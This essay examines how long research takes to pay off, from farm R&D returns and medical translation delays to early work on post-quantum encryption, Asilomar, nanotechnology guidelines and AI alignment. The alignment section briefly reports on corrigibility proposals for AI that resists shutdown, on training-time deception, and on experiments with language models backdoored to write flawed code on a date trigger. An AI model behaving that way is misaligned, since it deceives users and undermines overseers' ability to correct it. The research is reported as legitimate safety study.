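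Wheat shows how long research results can stay useful. The average age of the varieties in American fields, weighted by area, fell from 32.7 years in the 1920s to 13.2 in the 1960s as breeders released new ones more quickly. But breeders reuse old varieties as parents, so farmers may still benefit from a variety decades after they stop planting it. Pioneer 2375, a 1989 wheat that became one of the most popular in the country, has 133 documented varieties in its family tree, at least 31 of them from before 1920.

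### Why studies of industry assume shorter lags

Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, used long-run data on American farming to compare the main models of how research affects productivity over time. They rejected the models economists mostly use to study industry and economic growth, partly because of statistical tests and partly because the assumptions are implausible. A model in which research has its largest effect in the first year leaves no time to do the research, develop a product or persuade anyone to buy it. Many projects take five to ten years to affect productivity at all, but if the modelled effect declines by 15% a year, only 44% of it is left after five years and 20% after ten.

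The preferred model is again a 50-year gamma curve. Its elasticity is 0.21, so a 1% larger knowledge stock raises productivity by about 0.21%. An extra dollar of research brings $18 in benefits. A 2023 draft of the paper had the same preferred lag, but the elasticity was 0.28 and the benefit $23, so the estimated return fell by about a fifth before publication.

Tests on farm data can show that the industrial model fails for farming, but they can't show the right lag for a software company. Farming has biological delays that much of industry lacks, and a new seed often has to be adapted to each region. Alston, Pardey and colleagues (2023), in *Slow Magic*, nevertheless think that many economists get the timing wrong, and leaving out the gestation period is an error in any industry.

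Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. A company's invention loses value to the company when rivals copy it or sell something better, even if customers still benefit from the idea. A lag that suits the company's accounts can therefore be far too short for a public funder, who cares about everyone's benefit. Even within industry, Alston and colleagues cite estimates of the yearly loss of value that range from −11% to 52%. A negative loss would mean that knowledge becomes more valuable with age.

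*Patents and R&D*, an econometric study of companies, found that most of the effect of research spending on patents came in the first year, with no strong evidence of a long lag. The sample was large but covered too few years to settle the question. Companies can also patent an invention long before anyone uses it, so a short lag between research and patents doesn't mean the research quickly became useful.

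### How a short lag inflates the returns

An economist with only fifteen years of spending data can't include research from thirty years ago. If public spending has grown steadily, recent and old spending rise together, and the economist's model attributes the benefits of the old research to recent research. This makes each recent dollar look more productive than it was and makes the benefits seem to arrive sooner, both of which raise the estimated rate of return. For example, a dollar that brings a benefit of $10 after 24 years returns about 10% a year, but the estimate rises to 26% if the model places that benefit in year 10.

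Leaving out late benefits also pushes the estimate down, so the overall direction isn't certain in theory. With a high rate of return, though, late benefits hardly count, and the upward errors will usually be larger. Alston and colleagues summarise estimates from 292 publications by the longest delay each study allowed:

| Longest delay allowed | Number of estimates | Median yearly return |
|---|---|---|
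| Up to 10 years | 370 | 56% |
| 11–20 years | 490 | 44% |
| 21–30 years | 358 | 54% |
| 31–40 years | 152 | 41% |
| Over 40 years | 113 | 19% |
| No limit | 57 | 35% |

Studies that allowed for lags of more than 40 years between research and its effects found much lower returns than those that allowed for ten, but returns do not fall steadily as the lag lengthens, and the studies also differ in the countries and kinds of research they cover. In *Dynamics in the Creation and Depreciation of Knowledge*, Alston, Craig and Pardey (1998) made a cleaner comparison for American farming by changing only the lag. When they let research affect output indefinitely, they estimated a real return of less than 10% a year, while the conventional short lag gave a much higher figure. Yet when Alston and his later colleagues shortened the lag in their state-level model, the estimated benefits rose in some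 versions but not in others, for reasons they could not fully explain.

The method of calculating a return can matter as much as the lag. The 2008 paper gives an average national return of 22.7% a year for state research, whereas Healthcare Economist reports 9 to 10% from a later paper by the same team. A rate of 22.7% describes the whole period only if people can reinvest the benefits at 22.7%. If they reinvest at 3% until year 50, benefits with a present value of $32 per dollar spent amount to a return of about 10% a year. A funder comparing two agendas by their rates of return should check that both rates make the same assumption about reinvestment.

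In *Knowledge productivity and the returns to agricultural research*, Andersen (2019), who had worked on the state-level estimates, calls the statistical evidence on lag profiles "especially weak" and points out that nobody has estimated one directly. Research spending changes so smoothly from year to year that economists can't separate the effect of research done 23 years ago from that of research done 24 years ago. For the state-level estimates, the team instead tried 64 gamma curves, all with a 50-year limit, and chose the one that fitted best, so the result could only be one of the shapes they had decided to try.

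Andersen worries more about research that the models leave out. Private companies have paid for about half of American farm research since the 1950s, and foreign research helps American farmers too. Both have tended to grow along with public spending, so when a model omits them, some of their effect is counted as a benefit of public research. This could make the estimated benefits too large even if the lag were right. Andersen still thinks a lag of 35 to 50 years is probably needed. *Agricultural R&D Lags from a Dual Perspective* repeats part of the analysis with a different measure of productivity and also finds longer lags than earlier studies assumed, but it too covers American farms, so it is only a partial check.

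### Patents, medicine and forgotten papers

Outside farming, researchers often track citations instead of spending. One group linked 32 million research articles to 4.8 million American patents. If a patent cites an engineering paper, that paper is one step away, and a theorem the paper cites is two steps away. About 80% of the articles that had been cited at least once connected to a later patent, and 61% of the patents connected to an earlier article. Linked articles and patents were usually two to four steps apart.

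This is good evidence that most cited science has some connection to invention, but weaker evidence that it was useful. Authors cite papers for many reasons, and an inventor might have managed without a theorem three steps back. The 80% also leaves out papers that nobody cited. But the steps help explain why useful research can look useless for years. If each step took six years, a theorem three steps away would take 18 years to reach a patent, and a funder who checked after ten would find citations from other papers but no patent.

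In medicine, people often quote a delay of 17 years between research and treatment. Three reviews arrived at that number, but they measured different, partly overlapping stretches of the process. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question*, found 23 papers that measured medical delays but could compare few of them, because the papers used different start and end points. They concluded that existing knowledge of these delays was of limited use to people who manage research.

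*Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 2008) measured the time from the first description of each of 32 medical interventions to the first very highly cited clinical study of its benefits. The median was 24 years overall, 17 years for interventions that held up in later research, and 44 years for those that later research contradicted or found less effective. A long wait before a result attracts attention is therefore no sign that the result is especially good.

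Some papers are rarely cited for decades before they attract attention. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) examined the citation histories of about 22 million papers. It scored each paper by drawing a straight line from its citations in its first year to those in its most-cited year, then measuring how far its actual citations fell below the line in between. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. One with no citations for 39 years and 40 in the next scores 760. A 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on the foundations of quantum mechanics has one of the highest scores, because its citations rose sharply only in the 1990s.

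Ke and colleagues found no clear line between papers that are recognized late and ordinary ones. Delays range continuously from short to long, and recognition often comes when people in a different field find a use for the work. Very long delays are uncommon, however, and a paper that nobody has cited for 39 years will most likely never become famous. A funder who knows that some neglected papers turned out to be valuable still can't tell which of today's neglected papers will.

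### Looking back from finished technologies

In the 1960s, the US government funded two large studies of which research had led to useful technology. They reached nearly opposite conclusions.

*Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967) describes a Department of Defense study of about 20 weapons systems. Teams of scientists and engineers identified about 700 advances that had made the systems better than their predecessors. They classed 91% of the advances as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two advances, came from basic research with no practical aim. Many scientists took this finding as an attack on public funding for basic research.

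The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of that research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. It follows five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, through 341 important events. It classes 70% of the events as research with no particular application in mind, 20% as research with a practical mission and 10% as development.

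Much of the gap comes from how far back each group looked. Project Hindsight covered roughly 20 years, while TRACES went back 50 years or more. In the TRACES cases, research without a practical aim peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so a 20-year window would have missed the busiest period. About 90% of that research was complete ten years before the innovation. Sherwin and Isenson knew about this limitation, and wrote that undirected science had been immensely valuable over fifty years or more.

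The farm estimates suggest how large such an error can be. If spending is constant and the weights follow the gamma curve that peaks at 24 years, only about a quarter of the knowledge stock comes from research of the last 20 years. Someone who looked back only 20 years would miss about three-quarters of the research that is helping farmers today, mostly the early stages. With the industrial curve, the same window would cover 97% of the stock.

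The length of the window does not fully explain the studies' results. Project Hindsight looked for improvements in a newer weapon over an earlier one, so it ignored whatever science both relied on. TRACES chose innovations that were likely to have scientific roots. Each study's answer suited its sponsor. Longer windows are also a problem because almost any technology depends on some pure science if one goes back far enough. Radios, for example, depend on nineteenth-century physics, but that is not a reason to cut this year's engineering budget.

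For *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps asked other physicians to help choose the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine, such as open-heart surgery. They then traced the knowledge that each advance had needed, going back to the nineteenth century where necessary. Of the 529 articles they judged essential, 41% reported work that had no clinical aim at the time. This finding is much closer to that of TRACES than to that of Project Hindsight. The result depends on which articles count as essential, however, and Grant, Green and Mason re-examined the method in 2003 and concluded that it was neither repeatable nor reliable.

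### The work that nobody used

All of these look-back studies begin with successes. Suppose funders once supported 1,000 early projects, and 20 of them contributed to ten successful technologies. Someone who traced those technologies back would find early research behind all ten but would not see the other 980 projects, so the findings would be the same if those projects had never existed. Such a study can show that successful technologies needed early research, but not how often early research leads to success, which is what a funder choosing among early projects needs to know.

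To find that out, someone has to follow early work forward. *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) did this for 101 articles, published in leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983, that claimed a discovery had clear medical promise. By 2002, researchers had tested 27 of the discoveries in randomised trials. Five were licensed for clinical use, and only one was widely used.

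Five out of 101 may be too low, because the study followed the discoveries for only about 20 years. The successful treatments in the 2008 study took a median of 24 years, so some of the 101 could still have become useful later. But all 101 appeared in leading journals with a claimed medical use, so the rate for ordinary basic research is probably lower.

The farm studies largely avoid this kind of selection because the knowledge stock includes spending on failed projects, so the average benefit of $18 or $32 per dollar already accounts for them. But that average covers thousands of projects in a field where farmers could try each new seed as soon as it was ready. It can't show how often a single research agenda produces something useful when nobody can test its results for decades.

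## What became of research done decades ahead of a foreseen need?

No comparable averages seem to exist for research agendas aimed at a single distant situation, so the evidence must come from individual histories. Four differ enough to be worth comparing: encryption that resists quantum computers, safety rules for recombinant DNA, safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, and early theory on aligning advanced AI, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

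### Encryption against a future machine

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large quantum computer could quickly factor large numbers and solve a related problem about logarithms. The common public-key encryption systems, which let two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line, are secure only while nobody can solve these problems quickly. No machine could then run Shor's algorithm, but his proof showed which systems such a machine would break.

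Some replacements were invented before the threat was known. Robert McEliece published an encryption system based on error-correcting codes in 1978. At about the same time, Ralph Merkle worked out a new kind of digital signature, which shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Neither man was thinking of quantum computers, but Shor's algorithm doesn't break their systems. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai showed how to base cryptography on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In 2005 Oded Regev introduced a problem called learning with errors, in which an attacker has to recover hidden numbers from many equations that are all slightly wrong.

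The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for candidate systems in 2016 and accepted 69. It published its first three standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's proof. The main encryption standard is based on a variant of Regev's problem, and one of the two signature standards uses Merkle's ideas. Companies began using post-quantum encryption before the standards were final. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, switched it on in 2022, and by April 2026 more than 65% of the human traffic it received was encrypted this way (Cloudflare, 2026).

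Many candidates failed. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of the Rainbow signature system over a weekend on a laptop. A few months later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version of the SIKE encryption system in about an hour on a single processor core. Both systems had survived years of NIST's review. Much of the benefit of starting early was that people had time to attack the candidates.

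### When the need comes before the machine

An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Encryption that resists quantum computers is therefore needed before such a machine exists. Mosca (2015) turned this into a simple test in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*.

Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to migrate to new encryption, and z the number of years until someone has the machine. While the migration is going on, some messages still go out under the old encryption. The last of them leaves in year y and must stay secret until year y + x. If the machine arrives before then, anyone who recorded the message can read it too soon. An organisation should therefore act now if

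x + y > z

Suppose a hospital has to keep its records secret for 10 years (x), migrating to new encryption takes 8 (y), and a machine that can break its current encryption is 15 years away (z). Because 10 + 8 is three more than 15, the hospital is already three years late. Even if it starts today, the messages it sends in years 5 to 8 will become readable while they still need to be secret. In general, the exposed messages cover a period of x + y − z years. If x alone is larger than z, some of them have already been sent and no migration can protect them.

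Official deadlines give values for y. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) orders federal agencies to move their most sensitive systems to the new key exchange by the end of 2030 and to the new signatures by the end of 2031. For everything else, NIST will prohibit the old public-key methods after 2035, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). The table assumes that agencies finish exactly on time and gives the earliest date at which the machine could arrive without exposing anything.

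| Migration of key exchange ends | Data secret for 5 years | For 10 years | For 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2055 |
| End of 2035 | 2040 | 2045 | 2060 |

Nobody knows z, the time until a code-breaking quantum machine exists, but experts' estimates of it have been falling. Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. On average, the experts put the chance of such a machine within ten years at between 28% and 49%, depending on how one reads the ranges they chose, according to Digital Watch's *Experts warn of potential quantum disruption to blockchain security*. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* gave 19% to 34%. Even an agency that meets the 2030 deadline therefore has a substantial chance of exposing ten-year secrets, provided somebody is recording them.

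Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break common cryptographic systems have also fallen. In March 2026 the company Oratomic calculated that about 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, would be enough to break a widely used system called P-256. A 2021 estimate for RSA-2048, another common system, was 20 million qubits, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration*. The two figures are for different systems and different hardware, and outsiders can't fully check Oratomic's number because the company withheld crucial details.

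For signatures, x is usually close to zero, because a forger needs the machine when forging the signature. The test becomes y > z, and the 2031 deadline is too late if the machine arrives in 2030. Cloudflare thinks Google is worried about 2030. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that 2031 was "way too late" (*Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*). Agencies may miss even that deadline. Earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) mentions that a congressional watchdog found in October that agencies had not prepared adequately.

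Adding the years that research takes to Mosca's test also gives the latest date the research could start. Suppose the machine arrives at the end of 2035 and the data must stay secret for ten years. NIST needed eight years to choose its standards, and agencies have six years to adopt them. These add up to 24 years, so NIST should have started in 2011 rather than 2016. If migration takes 10 to 20 years, as it did before, the latest start was somewhere between 1997 and 2007. On these numbers, work on the problem in the 1990s was barely early enough, though it seemed very early at the time.

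Some of the mathematics would exist without the quantum threat. McEliece and Merkle published before Shor, and cryptographers were interested in lattices for other reasons. In 2009 Craig Gentry used lattices to show how a computer could work on encrypted data without decrypting it, which people had wanted since the 1970s. The testing would have been harder to replace. If NIST had waited for the alarming estimates of 2026 and then taken the same eight years, its standards would have arrived in 2034.

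The new systems could still fail. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) discusses new mathematics from the AI company Anthropic on the lattice problems behind them. It judges that the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Two days later, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for complete migration from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. NIST chose a backup for its main encryption standard in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*. The backup uses error-correcting codes, as McEliece's system did, so a breakthrough against lattices would not necessarily break both.

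### The Asilomar meeting

Biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in the 1970s had far less time. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The next step was to put the new DNA into living bacteria, but Berg stopped after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised the alarm. A year later, a new method made it easy to combine the DNA of any two organisms, so many laboratories could soon have produced something dangerous.

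In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments, and every laboratory seems to have complied. Scientists from around the world met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume. They set stricter precautions for riskier experiments and put off a few as too dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the resulting guidelines a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

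Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found little evidence that anyone at Asilomar was preparing for risks fifteen or more years away. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they spent little time on dangers even five years off, because they were busy with what was already possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California that studies risks from advanced AI, commissioned the case study because people often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can prepare for the dangers of a new technology, and it wanted to check whether that was true (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). Reporting this result reflects well on both Grace and MIRI, since a clear precedent for early action would have suited the institute better.

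The dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. The precautions may still have been justified, because even a small chance of an epidemic can warrant a few months' pause, and scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known the dangers were small. Grace is unsure how much the guidelines would have helped in an extreme case. She imagines organisms that escape about once a month and destroy civilisation at once. Precautions that halve the chance of escape would delay the disaster by only another month. The biologists had also developed a weakened strain of *E. coli* meant to die outside the laboratory, but it proved hardier than they believed.

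The guidelines' most durable benefit was better laboratory safety in general. Many scientists from other fields had moved into molecular biology without learning how to handle microbes, and Asilomar forced them to learn. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because laboratory safety was already a concern, and a meeting at Asilomar about a year and a half earlier had dealt with tumour viruses. Without the second meeting, governments might have written stricter rules of their own, as the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did for a time.

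The guidelines' focus on containment was poorly suited to some later needs. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* points out that Asilomar's legacy was to equate safety with containment, which is of little use for a crop meant to be grown outdoors.

### Guidelines for molecular nanotechnology

K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines that would build products atom by atom. Some might copy themselves, and in the worst case escaped copies could consume the living world, a scenario that became famous as "grey goo". In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped found, and a sister organisation held a workshop in Monterey, California, to write safety rules. Foresight published a version in June 2000 and later revised it several times.

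Under the rules, developers should not build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Each machine should depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature, or on instructions that people broadcast from outside. Any machine that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that a copying error scrambles the plan instead of producing a mutant. The group cited the NIH's DNA guidelines as an example of scientists regulating themselves.

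No developer has had to follow these rules, because nobody has built the machines. Policy on nanotechnology turned to more immediate problems, and in 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering were much more concerned about whether tiny manufactured particles are toxic. That year, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, because stationary factories would be simpler and more efficient. So even if the technology arrives, it may differ from what the workshop had in mind.

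Later engineers could probably reinvent the rules quickly. Biologists had the idea of an artificial dietary need long before the workshop. The weakened *E. coli* of the 1970s could not grow without nutrients that are scarce outside the laboratory, and in 2015 two groups engineered bacteria that need amino acids not found in nature. People who are about to build a self-copying machine will also know much more about it than the workshop's participants did. But the rules cost very little to produce. A weekend of discussion and some revisions may have been worth the money even if the chance of use was one in a thousand, but twenty years' salaries would be hard to justify at those odds.

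### Early theory on aligning AI

MIRI's own research is a more expensive bet. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, set out a research agenda for AI systems that greatly surpass people at reasoning. They expected that even small mistakes in such a system's goals could be disastrous. Nobody knew how the systems would work, so the agenda concentrated on questions that would remain open even with unlimited computing power. It gave the example of Claude Shannon, who in 1950 described how a computer could in principle play perfect chess, 47 years before a computer beat the world champion in a match.

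One question was corrigibility, or how to build a system that pursues a goal and still lets people correct it or switch it off. In a 2015 paper, Soares, Fallenstein and two colleagues examined several proposals and found that each failed. For example, a system designed to value being switched off exactly as much as continuing no longer resists, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. The method has strong theoretical guarantees but is far too slow to use.

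MIRI later moved away from the agenda. It began new lines of research in 2017, and from 2018 kept most of its results private. At the end of 2020 it told supporters that this newer work had largely failed. In January 2024 it began prioritizing policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Later that year it parted with the team that had continued the theoretical work.

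*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) took a different route. Paul Christiano and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind, also worried about advanced AI, but tested their ideas on systems they already had. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to give each clip a score R that predicts the person's choices:

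Probability of preferring A to B = e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A scores one point more than B, the program predicts that the person will prefer A about 73% of the time. The system then learns to do whatever earns high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would be hard to describe in code, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

OpenAI applied the method to language models. By early 2022, testers preferred answers from a model trained with it to those from a model more than a hundred times larger trained without it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in the same way, came out that November, five years after the paper.

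Critics doubted MIRI's agenda long before this. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder, gave the institute $500,000 but reported strong reservations about its progress and the relevance of its research. The main complaint now is that the theorists studied idealised agents with explicit goals, while companies went on to build neural networks, including chatbots, that don't use logical induction and whose goals nobody writes down.

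Defenders reply that this was never the agenda's purpose. Human comparisons can train a system only where people can tell good behaviour from bad, and the theorists were concerned with systems too capable for people to judge. The theorists also wanted to make confused questions clear enough to work on, and they could do that without producing a usable method. Open Philanthropy became more favourable to MIRI and gave it $3.75 million in 2017, partly because an outside machine learning specialist had reviewed *Logical Induction* very positively.

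The best evidence for the defenders is that later work took up the concepts. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, some of them linked to MIRI, described how a system might behave well during training only because doing so serves a different goal. Five years later, Hubinger and others at Anthropic tested part of the idea. They trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. The concept of corrigibility also spread, and Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models discuss how far the models should accept correction.

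This is real use, about ten years after the agenda, but a shared vocabulary and some experiments are worth much less than the solutions the theorists wanted. Others might have found the same questions without the agenda. Researchers at Berkeley published their own analysis of the off switch in 2016, although they had MIRI's paper to build on. The remaining value depends on whether someone completes the theory in time, perhaps with help from AI systems.

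Others would almost certainly have developed learning from human preferences without Christiano and his colleagues. Researchers had trained simpler systems this way several years earlier, and companies selling language models had strong reasons to make them follow instructions. The 2017 paper may have brought the method forward by a few years. Some people in the field regret this, because the method made chatbots profitable and drew more money into the technology it was meant to make safe. Christiano replied in 2023 that others would have developed it before long. If he is right, both the harm and the benefit of having it earlier were small.

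### Why some of the work found users

| Work | Time until wide use | Has the foreseen situation arrived? | Uses along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum cryptography | 28 years after Shor | No | Computing on encrypted data |
| Asilomar guidelines | About a year | The experiments did, the danger didn't | Safer laboratories |
| Nanotechnology guidelines | No use after 26 years | No | None known |
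| MIRI's theory | About 10 years for some concepts | Disputed | Vocabulary and experiments |
| Learning from preferences | 5 years | Disputed | Chatbots |

Foreseeing a specific threat was not enough to ensure that early work would be used. The Monterey workshop's guidelines addressed a very specific threat and went unused. The cryptographers had an advantage because the systems under threat already existed and they knew how the attack would work. They could try Shor's algorithm on a new system with pencil and paper, without waiting for a quantum computer. The nanotechnologists and MIRI's theorists, by contrast, had to guess what the machine itself would be like.

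The need for long preparation is a reason to start early, but it doesn't make the work succeed. The early start on replacing the world's encryption mattered a great deal because the replacement takes decades. Starting on guidelines in 1999 gained very little, since a workshop can write them in a few days at almost any time.

Early usefulness fits the record better, since everything in the table that people have used had some value before the foreseen situation arrived, or without it. The cause may run in both directions, because early uses keep an agenda funded and expose its mistakes, but researchers also find more uses for work that was good to begin with. The early use also may not be the one that matters. Learning from preferences has become very popular because of chatbots, but its use there hasn't shown that it can control a system that people can't judge.

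The work that spread also had an adopter with some power to get it used. The NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that ignored the Asilomar guidelines. NIST sets standards that government suppliers have to meet, and OpenAI could use its researchers' method in its own products. Foresight had no such adopter. The companies MIRI hoped to influence were building a kind of system that its theory didn't describe.

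Cryptography also had some luck. In April 2024, four months before NIST published its standards, Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten lattice systems. Other cryptographers found an error after about a week. If the algorithm had worked, cryptographers might have had to begin another long search after thirty years of good preparation, and their work would look as unsuccessful as the Monterey workshop even though they had done nothing wrong.

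### The limits of four cases

Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if they were a random sample and two had clearly succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. These cases were not chosen at random, and they leave out forgotten research agendas, much as the studies of finished technologies left out unused projects.

Searches for more cases have found few. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six in which scientists or companies restrained themselves in a situation like the one in AI. AI Impacts looked for people who acted early against a distant danger. Its example is the physicist Leó Szilárd, who patented the nuclear chain reaction by 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The first collection also includes Szilárd and Asilomar, so the second adds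 less evidence than it seems to.

The four cases are also not independent. The nanotechnology guidelines were based partly on the DNA guidelines, and MIRI commissioned the study of Asilomar. Merkle took part in the Monterey workshop twenty years after inventing the signatures that are now part of a US standard. One person's early work can evidently end up in either group, so a researcher's record may be little help in judging a particular agenda.

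The cases also cannot show which of four possible causes led to success: a specific threat, long preparation, partial uses or a powerful adopter. These causes can be present or absent in sixteen combinations, and the cases cover at most five. Cryptography had all four, so any of them could explain its success.

The verdicts also depend on when someone makes them. In 2014, twenty years after Shor's proof, hardly anyone was using post-quantum cryptography, and a sceptical funder could have listed it with the nanotechnology guidelines. Those guidelines are now 26 years old, and Shor's result was 28 years old when Cloudflare switched on the new encryption.

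## How well can anyone foresee which research a distant situation will call for?

A funder who backs an agenda for a distant need is forecasting that the situation will arise, that people will then lack particular knowledge, and that this project will deliver it. The funder of the theory gave the situation a 50% chance of arising and the theory a 30% chance of fitting the technology, but assumed that the theorists would succeed. If they have only a 50% chance of success, the theory's expected value falls from 60 to 30.

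Researchers have checked some forecasts of distant situations, and they have checked how well reviewers pick projects over shorter periods. Hardly anyone seems to have checked forecasts of which knowledge will matter.

### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead for Open Philanthropy, which had funded MIRI. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Many of these forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991, and whether they were right depends on whether that means thousands of users or billions. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is much easier to judge (the actual figure was about 370).

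Precise forecasts have other problems. Forecasters rarely wrote down how confident they were, so someone who was right half the time might have been well aware of the uncertainty or wildly overconfident. It is also hard to know how difficult the questions were, and anyone can build a good record by predicting the obvious. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard if nobody planned to check their answers. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises ever checked. He commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but some of the same problems made its results hard to learn from.

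The few studies that score forecasts have conflicting results. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) summarises several. In 2013 Fye and colleagues counted a technology forecast as successful if it missed by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so a forecast for 20 years ahead could be six years out and still count. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more. Fye and colleagues thought the long-range forecasts did worse than random guesses, though Muehlhauser doesn't find their model of a random guess convincing.

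Other forecasts look more accurate. Forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 were about 80% correct for computers and communications, but less than about 50% in other fields. In 1981 forecasters judged which of 18 developments in mental health care would happen by 2011, and they got 13 right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

Armies have to look far ahead because a major weapons programme can take about two decades, and the science behind it another ten years. Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, ran a larger test using 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), giving 637 scores. Kott and Perconti call the overall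 accuracy "quite high" and think that such forecasts can guide investment in long-term research.

Removing the forecasters' caveats made the test harder, but the test was lenient in other ways. A technology counted as available if any advanced country had tested a complete system by 2020, even if it had done so twenty years earlier. The test also covered only technologies that people had predicted, so a technology that nobody foresaw couldn't lower the score. A funder needs to know about those surprises, because they can make an agenda obsolete. Accuracy also differed greatly between technologies for handling information and those with physical effects, such as weapons, so one overall figure would be a poor guide to any particular agenda.

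### Slow changes in world politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had forecasters give probabilities, which allows much better scoring. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely countries were to declare, within 5, 10 and 25 years, that they had nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also estimated how likely borders were to change. The last outcomes were not known until 2022.

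The study used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The table compares the forecasters with a formula that gives every country the same probability. That probability is how often the change happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

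| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: formula | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: formula | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, but at 25 years they were still more accurate than the formula. On nuclear weapons, the specialists gave an average 25-year probability of 72% to the countries that later declared them and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Being a specialist made no difference to accuracy on borders.

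*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock and colleagues to three commentators, discusses political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. For example, a country needs both the means to build a nuclear bomb and a reason to want one, and specialists can look for each. Borders change for too many different reasons for specialists to do the same. The quantum threat to encryption resembles the nuclear case because engineers can list what a code-breaking quantum computer still needs. A funder might reasonably trust a long-range forecast more when its supporters can produce such a list.

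These results rest on very little data, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers in the period. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing matters to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they admit they were asking easy questions in a quiet period of history. The specialists also gave Iran, on average, a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power. If Iran had built a bomb and set off an arms race in the region, their lead would have narrowed.

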